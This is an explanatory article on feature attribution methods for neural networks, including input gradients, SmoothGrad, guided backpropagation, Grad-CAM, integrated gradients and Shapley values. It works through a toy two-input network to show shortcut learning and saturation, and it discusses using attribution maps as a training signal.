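# Feature attribution in neural networks and its use as a training signal

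## What an attribution map is and why anyone would train on one

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. An attribution method gives each part of the input (a pixel, an image region, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance to the prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines such a method as one that takes a model and an input of d values and returns d importance numbers, one per value. The whole set of numbers for one input and one prediction is an attribution map. For images, people usually draw the map as a coloured layer over the picture, so it is also called a saliency map or heat map.

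Researchers developed most of these methods to examine networks after training. Since the late 2010s, some have also used the maps during training. They measure how much a network's map differs from one they would prefer, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. They hope that a network with a better map will also base its answers on better evidence, but whether it does is still disputed.

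### Scores, gradients and losses

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes a score for every class on a fixed list. These scores can be any size, positive or negative. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses their standard name, logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "sheep" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

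An attribution method can explain either the raw score or the probability. The difference matters because the probability of "cow" also rises when the sheep score falls. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the raw score in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, while Wang and colleagues allow either.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on examples with known labels. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. In the example, it is 0.13 if the photograph shows a cow and 2.13 if it shows a sheep. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, which measure how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

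We can also differentiate the score with respect to each input value while holding the weights fixed. The result, called the input gradient, describes how the score responds to tiny changes in this particular input.

A loss can also measure things other than wrong answers. Researchers often train on a sum:

total loss = label loss + λ × extra term

The researcher chooses λ. At λ = 0 the extra term has no effect, and at a very large λ training lowers the extra term even if the model labels fewer examples correctly. A familiar extra term is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. To train on attributions, the researcher computes the extra term from the attribution map. The map depends on the weights, so gradient descent can change the map by changing the weights.

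### Shortcuts

The label loss depends only on the network's answers, so two rules that give the same answers on the training data have the same loss, however much they differ on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which networks learned rules that failed on other data. One network recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Grass and the metal token are shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

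Ordinary testing does not catch this, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched the label. The training data did not distinguish shape as the intended rule, because position separated the two classes equally well. The moons were also smaller, so even a count of white pixels would have worked.

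Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that gives written answers to questions about images. When an image showed only an object's usual background, the model answered that the object was present in 61% of cases.

### A network with two inputs

The problem fits into a network small enough to check by hand. Let x1 be the object and x2 the background, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The score is

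f = clip(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. No softmax follows; f is the final output. Two ReLU units compute it. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a standard component of neural networks that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If z stands for 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.5, then f = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

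The training data contain only two inputs: (1,1), the object on its usual background, labelled 1, and (0,0), with neither object nor background, labelled 0. For (1,1), z is 3.5, the two units give 3.5 and 2.5, and the score is 1. For (0,0), z is −0.5, both units give 0, and the score is 0. Both scores match their labels, so further gradient descent on the labels doesn't change the network.

When the input is the background alone, (0,1), z is 1.5 and the units output 1.5 and 0.5. The score is 1, so the network detects an object where there is none.

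Many other networks fit the same data. Any weights w1 and w2 that add up to at least 1.5 can replace the two 2s and keep both training answers correct. The table compares f with a network that has no weight on the background and one that has no weight on the object.

| Input (x1, x2) | In the training data? | Right answer | f | Object only: clip(2·x1 − 0.5, 0, 1) | Background only: clip(2·x2 − 0.5, 0, 1) |
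|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

f outputs 1 when either input is present, so it classifies the object correctly even without its background and is not simply a background detector. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a very similar network because several attribution methods have trouble when either input alone is enough to push the output to its maximum.

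### Marking what should matter

A person who knows the task can supply what the labels leave out by marking which parts of an input are relevant. This marking is called an annotation mask. In the two-input example, the mask marks only x1, so it is (1,0). Conventions vary, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) instead marks the parts that should be irrelevant, so its mask would be (0,1).

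For images, the usual forms are boxes and outlines, according to *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training methods that use explanations. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), a paper on medical scans, points out that a box around a lesion also includes normal tissue, and that a network pushed to fill the box would learn to spread its evidence over healthy regions.

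Other forms ask less of the annotator, or ask for something different:

- **Clicks.** For *ExDDV* (2025), a dataset of deepfake videos, people clicked on the visual flaws.
- **Gaze.** *Follow My Eye* (2022) recorded where radiologists looked as they read images. This took at least 30% less time than having the same radiologists draw boxes.
- **Highlighting.** *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) had ten people mark the key regions of photographs with a stylus, and also collected relevant words in posts from online discussion groups. Pooling the image markings gives a weighted mask, in which a region counts for more if more people marked it.

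### Inspecting, comparing and changing

The oldest use of an attribution map is to look at it, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) did in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, building on an existing medical image network called PubMedCLIP, and it reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally. They then used an attribution method that explains why a network represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, the similarity came from text-like annotations that appeared on both. Despite its overall accuracy, the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans in the more varied part of the data.

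Inspecting maps one by one is slow and depends heavily on the viewer's judgment. With human annotation masks, researchers can instead compute how well the maps agree with the masks across a whole dataset. They can report this score alongside accuracy, but measuring it doesn't change the network.

Changing the network takes the extra loss term. Gao and colleagues write the general form with two of them:

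total loss = label loss + α × (distance between map and mask) + β × (penalty on the map alone)

The α term is attribution supervision, which needs annotation masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) gives typical choices for the distance between map and mask, such as the sum of their absolute differences. The β term is attribution regularisation, which needs no human annotation and rewards some general property of the map, such as high importance for only a few parts of the input.

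The two-input network f shows why someone might train on an attribution map. Both f and the object-only network have zero label loss, so the label loss alone doesn't favour either. Adding a term that grows with the importance of x2 would favour the object-only network, but only if the attribution method assigns x2 some importance in f. It may not, because (1,1) is the only nonzero training input.

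### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network's output depends on, or on plausibility, which is how well it matches what people consider relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Most later work on the subject starts from their distinction, though the terms vary ("fidelity" for faithfulness, "alignment" for something close to plausibility).

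Suppose a method applied to f at (1,1) assigned all the importance to x1. The map would match the annotation mask perfectly, so it would be as plausible as possible. But it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that f doesn't use the background, since f also outputs 1 when only the background is present.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people can't check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For the same reason, they reject human labels as a test of faithfulness. Labels reflect people's views of what the model should do, and an explanation must be faithful even when the model's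 prediction is wrong.

Agreement with an annotation mask therefore measures only plausibility, which is easy to confuse with faithfulness. Gao and colleagues list faithfulness and alignment as separate criteria, but they illustrate faithfulness with a medical model whose explanations match the diagnostic reasoning of human experts. Matching human reasoning is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions.

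Measuring faithfulness is harder because nobody has a correct map to compare against. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and checking how the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". Jacovi and Goldberg thought a method that is faithful everywhere would probably never be found, so they argued for asking how faithful a method is on a given model and task.

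### What researchers disagree about

One disagreement is over the meaning of "importance". Wang and colleagues observe that it has no rigorous mathematical definition, and that a single prediction cannot determine d separate numbers. In the two-input network, if the two numbers only had to add up to the score of 1, then (1,0), (0,1) and (0.5,0.5) would all qualify. A method therefore has to specify what it measures, such as how the score responds to a small change in x1, how much x1 contributes to the score compared with an empty input, or how the score changes when x1 is removed. These are all reasonable measures, but they do not all give the same answer for f at (1,1).

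Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a map means little unless those assumptions are stated. They warn against reading importance as causal effect, which most methods do not measure unless further assumptions hold. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work.

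The other disagreement is over whether to train on these maps at all. Ross and colleagues were motivated by a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. They argue that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then constraining the explanations to fit expert knowledge should make the behaviour fit it too. Critics doubt that the explanations are faithful, and some also doubt that constraining them would correct the behaviour, because training might improve the map while the network keeps using the shortcut.

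A more direct approach is to change the training data. In the two-input example, anyone who knows that the background is irrelevant could add (0,1) with the label 0, and f would no longer fit the data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared this approach with training on the map, using images with planted shortcuts. Losses on the map increased agreement with the masks the most, but training on images with everything but the object removed did more to change which evidence the network used, at least where the shortcut could be cut away from the object.

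Both routes assume the human marking is correct, which is also questionable. Gao and colleagues warn that annotators miss parts of the input that matter, in which case training on their marking teaches the network to ignore useful evidence.

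## Importance as sensitivity: gradients and class activation maps

Importance can be defined as sensitivity, meaning that a part of the input matters to a prediction if a small change to that part would change the score. Suppose brightening one pixel by a tiny amount raises the "cow" score three hundred times as much as brightening another by the same amount. The network is more sensitive to the first pixel, and anyone can check this by running the network on the two altered images.

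This definition is appealing because, once the researcher has picked a score to explain, the answer is a mathematical fact about the network. The researcher doesn't have to decide what the photograph would look like with a part missing, or choose a blank image to compare it with. The answer is the input gradient, which also takes little computation.

### The input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image x⁰ a linear function approximates it:

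S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ wᵢ · (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰

S is the raw score of the class. The weights wᵢ form the gradient of S with respect to the input, and their absolute values form the attribution map. A colour pixel has three weights (for red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value of the three. The map then has one number per pixel, at the full resolution of the image.

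Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives all these derivatives at once. It starts at the score and works back through the layers with the chain rule, which takes about one extra pass through the network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so nudging them one at a time would take 150,528 passes.

The maps do carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network only on class labels, then used its maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the 2013 ImageNet challenge, the method failed on 46.4% of the images, meaning that none of its five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. The winning entry, which trained on boxes, failed on 29.9%. This is evidence of plausibility, since the test compares the maps with boxes that people drew.

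### Saturation

In the two-input network, f = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), with z = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.5. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. So

∂f/∂x1 = ∂f/∂x2 = 2·[z > 0] − 2·[z > 1]

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. At (1,1), z is 3.5, both conditions hold, and the derivative is 2 − 2 = 0. At (0,0), z is −0.5, neither holds, and the derivative is again 0. The gradient is (0,0) at both training inputs, although the score rises from 0 to 1 between them. It differs from zero only where x1 + x2 lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the training data contain no such input.

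This is usually called saturation. An input has pushed the score onto a flat stretch, where small changes to the input no longer affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A function can also be flat before a ReLU unit becomes active. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows this for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (0,0), and adds that the smoother units common in language models have nearly flat regions with the same effect.

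The softmax adds another flat region. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two raw scores. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.11 when p is 0.88 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the map gets fainter as the network becomes more confident. Taking the gradient of the raw score instead avoids this part of the problem.

Someone who holds the sensitivity view can reply that zero is the correct answer. At (1,1), no small change to x1 or x2 would alter the score, and even removing either input entirely leaves it at 1. A map that gave x1 a positive number would hide the fact that the score doesn't depend on either input as long as the other is present.

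The reply is sound if importance means what the gradient measures. It is harder to accept in the one-input example, where x gets an importance of zero even though nothing else could have produced the output. Shrikumar and colleagues see a limitation in gradients because they describe only the behaviour at one point and ignore how the output changes over a range of inputs.

For shortcuts, the relevant input changes are large. Checking whether f relies on the background requires knowing what it does when the background appears without the object, and (0,1) is far from (1,1). The input gradient does not show this. The object-only and background-only networks also have a gradient of (0,0) at both training inputs, so all three networks have identical maps on the training data. A loss that penalises the gradient on x2 would be zero for each of them, so it would not favour the object-only network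 during training.

Large networks rarely saturate this completely, and their gradient maps are not blank, but the maps can understate the importance of strong evidence when the score has already levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that gradients then concentrate on irrelevant features.

### Multiplying by the input

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the input value:

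aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much each input contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to it. In a linear model with score Σ wᵢxᵢ, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what input i adds to the score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, on a linear model, any method with three standard properties must give this answer when the input is compared with an input of zeros. In a deep network the product is only an estimate, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.

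The estimate can be poor. At (0.25, 0.25), f has a score of 0.5 and a gradient of (2,2), so gradient times input is (0.5, 0.5). These add up to 1, twice the score, because the constant −0.5 inside the network is not attributed to either input. Shrikumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, a single unit ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the attribution of x is 0. Just above, it jumps to slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to zero. At (1,1) the gradient of f is zero, so gradient times input is also zero.

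Multiplication also makes the map depend on how the image encodes colour. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the ball never appears on the map, however much the network relies on it. They also warn that these maps look sharper partly because they contain a copy of the image. An edge in the photograph becomes an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

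### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs usually look like a scatter of bright dots, loosely clustered around the object. Smilkov and colleagues think a likely reason is that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they take seriously the possibility that the map is accurate and the network does depend on scattered pixels. When they moved an image a very short way in a random direction, the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal, even though people could not tell the first image from the last and the network classified every step correctly.

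This is unsurprising in ReLU networks, whose score is made of flat pieces joined at angles. The gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which happens at very many places in a large network. In f, the gradient is (0,0) at (0.12, 0.12) and (2,2) at (0.13, 0.13), while the score rises only from 0 to 0.02.

Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, proposed with the RectGrad method, that irrelevant features can also activate ReLU units and that backpropagation then carries a gradient back to those features. RectGrad therefore blocks the signal at any unit where the product of activation and incoming signal falls below a threshold.

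SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂S/∂x at (x + noise), summed over n random draws

The noise is Gaussian, and in the SmoothGrad experiments a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best. The maps changed little beyond about 50 noisy copies, and averaging that many takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. With enough copies, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of the score function, so the method still measures sensitivity, but over a wider neighbourhood.

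That is enough to produce a nonzero map at some points where f is flat. With noise of 0.2 on each input, the average gradient of f at (0,0) is about (0.37, 0.37), because many of the noisy copies land on the slope. At (1,1), only about one copy in 200,000 lands there, so a map made from 50 copies will almost certainly still be zero for both inputs.

The evidence that smoothing improves maps was a visual comparison on 200 random images, in which Smilkov and colleagues judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients. If the network does depend on scattered pixels, smoothing hides that dependence. The method can also add noise. Some of the noisy copies contain pixel values that no real image can have, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

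The noise depends on the network as well as on the method. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a one-layer model H(w·x) with a smooth function H and prove that

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

So the map changes little between similar images if the score curves gently and the weights are small. They also compared ordinary networks with ones trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this training raised the gradient's Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68, which means the importance was concentrated on fewer pixels. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5%.

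### Guided backpropagation

Changing the rule for passing the gradient back through a ReLU unit can also produce cleaner pictures. Let a be the unit's input during the forward pass and g the signal that arrives from the layer above during the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes g on if a is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduces guided backpropagation, which passes g on only if both a and g are positive. This discards every signal from a unit that lowers the score, and takes the same amount of computation as a plain gradient.

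Guided backpropagation produces a crisp result, often with clear outlines of eyes or fur. But Springenberg and colleagues state that it is not a true gradient, and it's not obvious what it measures instead. At (1,1), the signals reaching the first and second units of f are +1 and −1. Ordinary backpropagation adds them and gets zero. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and gives (2,2), which appears to fix saturation.

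The function f can also take the form 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)), which has the same output for every input. Here the outer ReLU has a negative input at (1,1), so it blocks the signal and the guided map is (0,0). Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different maps, because the map depends on the network's structure. Shrikumar and colleagues used a structure of this kind when they reported that guided backpropagation fails on saturated inputs.

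On photographs, guided maps also vary too little with the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) show a picture of a cat and a dog for which the maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. They also asked people which of two objects in a picture a map was explaining. With guided backpropagation, people chose correctly 44% of the time. Later tests that randomise a network's weights raised further doubts about the method.

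### Class activation maps

The remaining methods work inside the network, without pixel-level detail. They were designed for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector, or channel, produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as complex as a head or a wheel.

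Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, relies on a network with a very simple ending. The network averages each feature map Aᵏ over its Z cells, a step known as global average pooling, and the class score is a weighted sum of those averages. Reordering the sums gives the map:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏᵢⱼ

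The score is exactly the average of the map's cells, so each cell contributes a definite share. Computing the map takes only a forward pass, but most networks of the time did not end in the layers it requires. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They also removed some convolutional layers to get grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells, because GoogLeNet's original 7 by 7 grid was too coarse to locate objects well.

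Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining by using gradients in place of the weights wₖ. Selvaraju and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate from the raw class score to those feature maps, and average the gradient over each one to get a channel weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative cells to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
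4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in values between the cells by interpolation.

Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has two channels. The "horn" channel is 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the "water" channel is 2 in both bottom cells and 0 at the top. If their weights for "cow" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −0.5 in each bottom cell. The ReLU sets negative values to 0, so the map highlights only the top left cell and never shows evidence against the class.

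If a network ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, as CAM requires, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map up to a constant factor and Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The gradient of a class score at the last feature maps is the same for every image in such a network, so it can't saturate. In networks with further ReLU layers after the feature maps, the gradient can vary between images and can saturate.

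Even with the simple ending, the methods avoid saturation partly by stopping at a feature map instead of continuing back to the image. If f were one cell of that map, CAM would correctly assign importance to the cell, but it could not show whether the object or the background had activated it. Enlarging the grid also assumes that a cell's value comes from the matching patch of the image, but a cell deep in the network can depend on a much wider area.

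Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images, recording how much the score changed, and comparing the results with each method's map. Grad-CAM had the highest rank correlation, at 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, but even that is weak agreement.

The maps can still be useful. In the same paper, a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which led the researchers to find that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

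| Method | Cost per map | Resolution | Result for f at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | one forward and one backward pass | every pixel | (0,0) |
| Gradient times input | the same | every pixel | (0,0) |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 of each | every pixel | almost always (0,0) |
| Guided backpropagation | one forward and one backward pass | every pixel | (2,2) or (0,0), depending on the wiring |
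| CAM | one forward pass, after retraining | about 14 by 14 cells | none (f has no feature maps) |
| Grad-CAM | one forward and part of a backward pass | about 14 by 14 cells | none (f has no feature maps) |

### Use on current models

Gradient methods remain in wide use. Bhusal and colleagues count the plain input gradient among the most popular tools for image classifiers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) treats gradient-based methods as the reference point for research on activation maps.

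Many vision models are now vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then repeatedly mix information between the tokens. An extra token, the class token, often collects the information for the final answer. Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to them has to choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a single transformer block that could be used, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the block's final output.

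If a vision transformer computes its score from the class token alone, the patch tokens that leave the last block do not affect the score, so their gradients are exactly zero and a Grad-CAM map made there is blank. Using the tokens from before the last attention step avoids this, but earlier layers have already mixed information from other patches into each token. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, and most of them do not fully explain how, so two maps called "Grad-CAM" may measure different things.

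Researchers also use these methods on models that combine images with text. For CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, the similarity between the two replaces the class score. Bilgiç et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, describe this use of Grad-CAM along with two methods made for transformers. LeGrad traces gradients to the patch tokens, and CheferCAM combines attention maps with their gradients. For models that generate text, each generated word needs its own map. *DEX-AR* (2026) adapts Grad-CAM to do this for LLaVA, BakLLaVA, PaliGemma and Florence-2, as a baseline for a newer method.

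These methods all require access to the network's internals. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that outsiders can query many of the strongest multimodal models but cannot compute their gradients, so it is more practical to alter the input and observe how the output changes. Developers who train their own networks do not have this limit, because training already requires gradients.

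## Importance as a share of the output: integrated gradients, Shapley values and relevance propagation

The two-input network f outputs 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), so the object and the background must together have produced the 1. Yet the input gradient at (1,1) is zero. On a second view of importance, an attribution map should divide the whole score among the inputs. By that standard, a map of zeros for a score of 1 is wrong, even if it accurately describes the effect of small changes.

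This view is appealing because people can read the numbers as amounts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* mentions a model that sets insurance premiums from credit records. If such a model charges a customer $300 more than the standard rate, the customer can reasonably ask how much of that comes from a missed payment, and a list of derivatives doesn't answer that question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that a negative number means the input lowered the score.

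To divide a score, one first needs a starting point to measure it from. This is the baseline input x′, such as a black image, and it stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to. The requirement is called completeness:

Σᵢ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Here F is the score. With a single input, completeness determines the attribution. In the one-input example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives x the full 1. With two inputs, many different attributions satisfy completeness. For the two-input network with baseline (0,0), even (7,−6) does, so a method needs further rules to choose among them.

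### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, follow the score along a straight line from the baseline to the input and add up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

With a black baseline, α = 0.5 is the image at half brightness. For f, the points on the line from (0,0) to (1,1) are (α,α), where z = 4α − 0.5. The gradient is 2 for both inputs while α is between 0.125 and 0.375, and 0 everywhere else. Each integral is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the attributions are (0.5,0.5). The input gradient, taken at (1,1), is 0 because f changes only earlier on the path.

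Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the score at point α on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients, so this sum equals F(x) − F(x′). The equality still holds for a ReLU network if the line crosses the network's corners only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give max(x1, x2) as an exception. The line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along a corner the whole way, so the gradient doesn't exist on it and the integrated gradients are undefined.

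In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. The 2017 paper reports that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness provides a check on the approximation. For f, ten steps give (0.4, 0.4), which add up to 0.8 instead of 1, and twenty steps give exactly (0.5, 0.5).

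Attributions can add up to the correct total even when the individual shares are poor. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that the score often rises sharply early on the path and then levels off, but gradients from the flat stretch still make up a noticeable part of the final map. Split Integrated Gradients leaves that stretch out. Guided Integrated Gradients bends the path so that the pixels with the smallest derivatives change first, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image. Wang and colleagues conclude that visible noise remains even so.

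### What the axioms settle

The 2017 paper argued for its method from axioms because its authors could not find an experiment that separated a badly behaved network from a bad attribution method. Five of the axioms recur throughout the literature:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute that output.
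- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference in score.
- Linearity: if a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the score gets zero.

Integrated gradients satisfy all five. So does any method that integrates gradients along another path from the baseline to the input, as long as no input reverses direction along the path. For f, raising x1 before x2 gives attributions of (1,0), because the score has already reached 1 before x2 changes. The opposite order gives (0,1).

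The 2017 paper also claimed that such path methods are the only ones to satisfy four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. It based this claim on an economic theorem about sharing a project's cost. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim is false. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's score can fall when an input increases. Without those assumptions, path methods whose paths double back also satisfy the four axioms.

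They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the score, no attribution may be negative. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over routes along which no input reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition.

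That is still a large family, and singling out the straight line takes more axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that it is the only single path without backtracking that satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance. Symmetry requires equal attributions for interchangeable inputs with equal values. Scale invariance requires that converting an input from, say, Fahrenheit to Celsius leave its attribution unchanged. They also give a characterisation that doesn't assume a path. It uses scale invariance, some of the earlier axioms and proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to its input when the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the inputs. They admit that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a network.

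The repaired uniqueness results are sound, but they are only as persuasive as their extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method. The common axioms don't guarantee a useful map either. An impossibility theorem shows that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour.

### Shapley values and SHAP

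The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the members. For a network, the members are the inputs. Switch them one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, credit each with the change in score at its turn, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

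For f at (1,1), the two inputs can be added in either order. If the object comes first, it gets 1 and the background gets 0. If the background comes first, it gets 1 and the object gets 0. The average is (0.5,0.5), the same as for integrated gradients.

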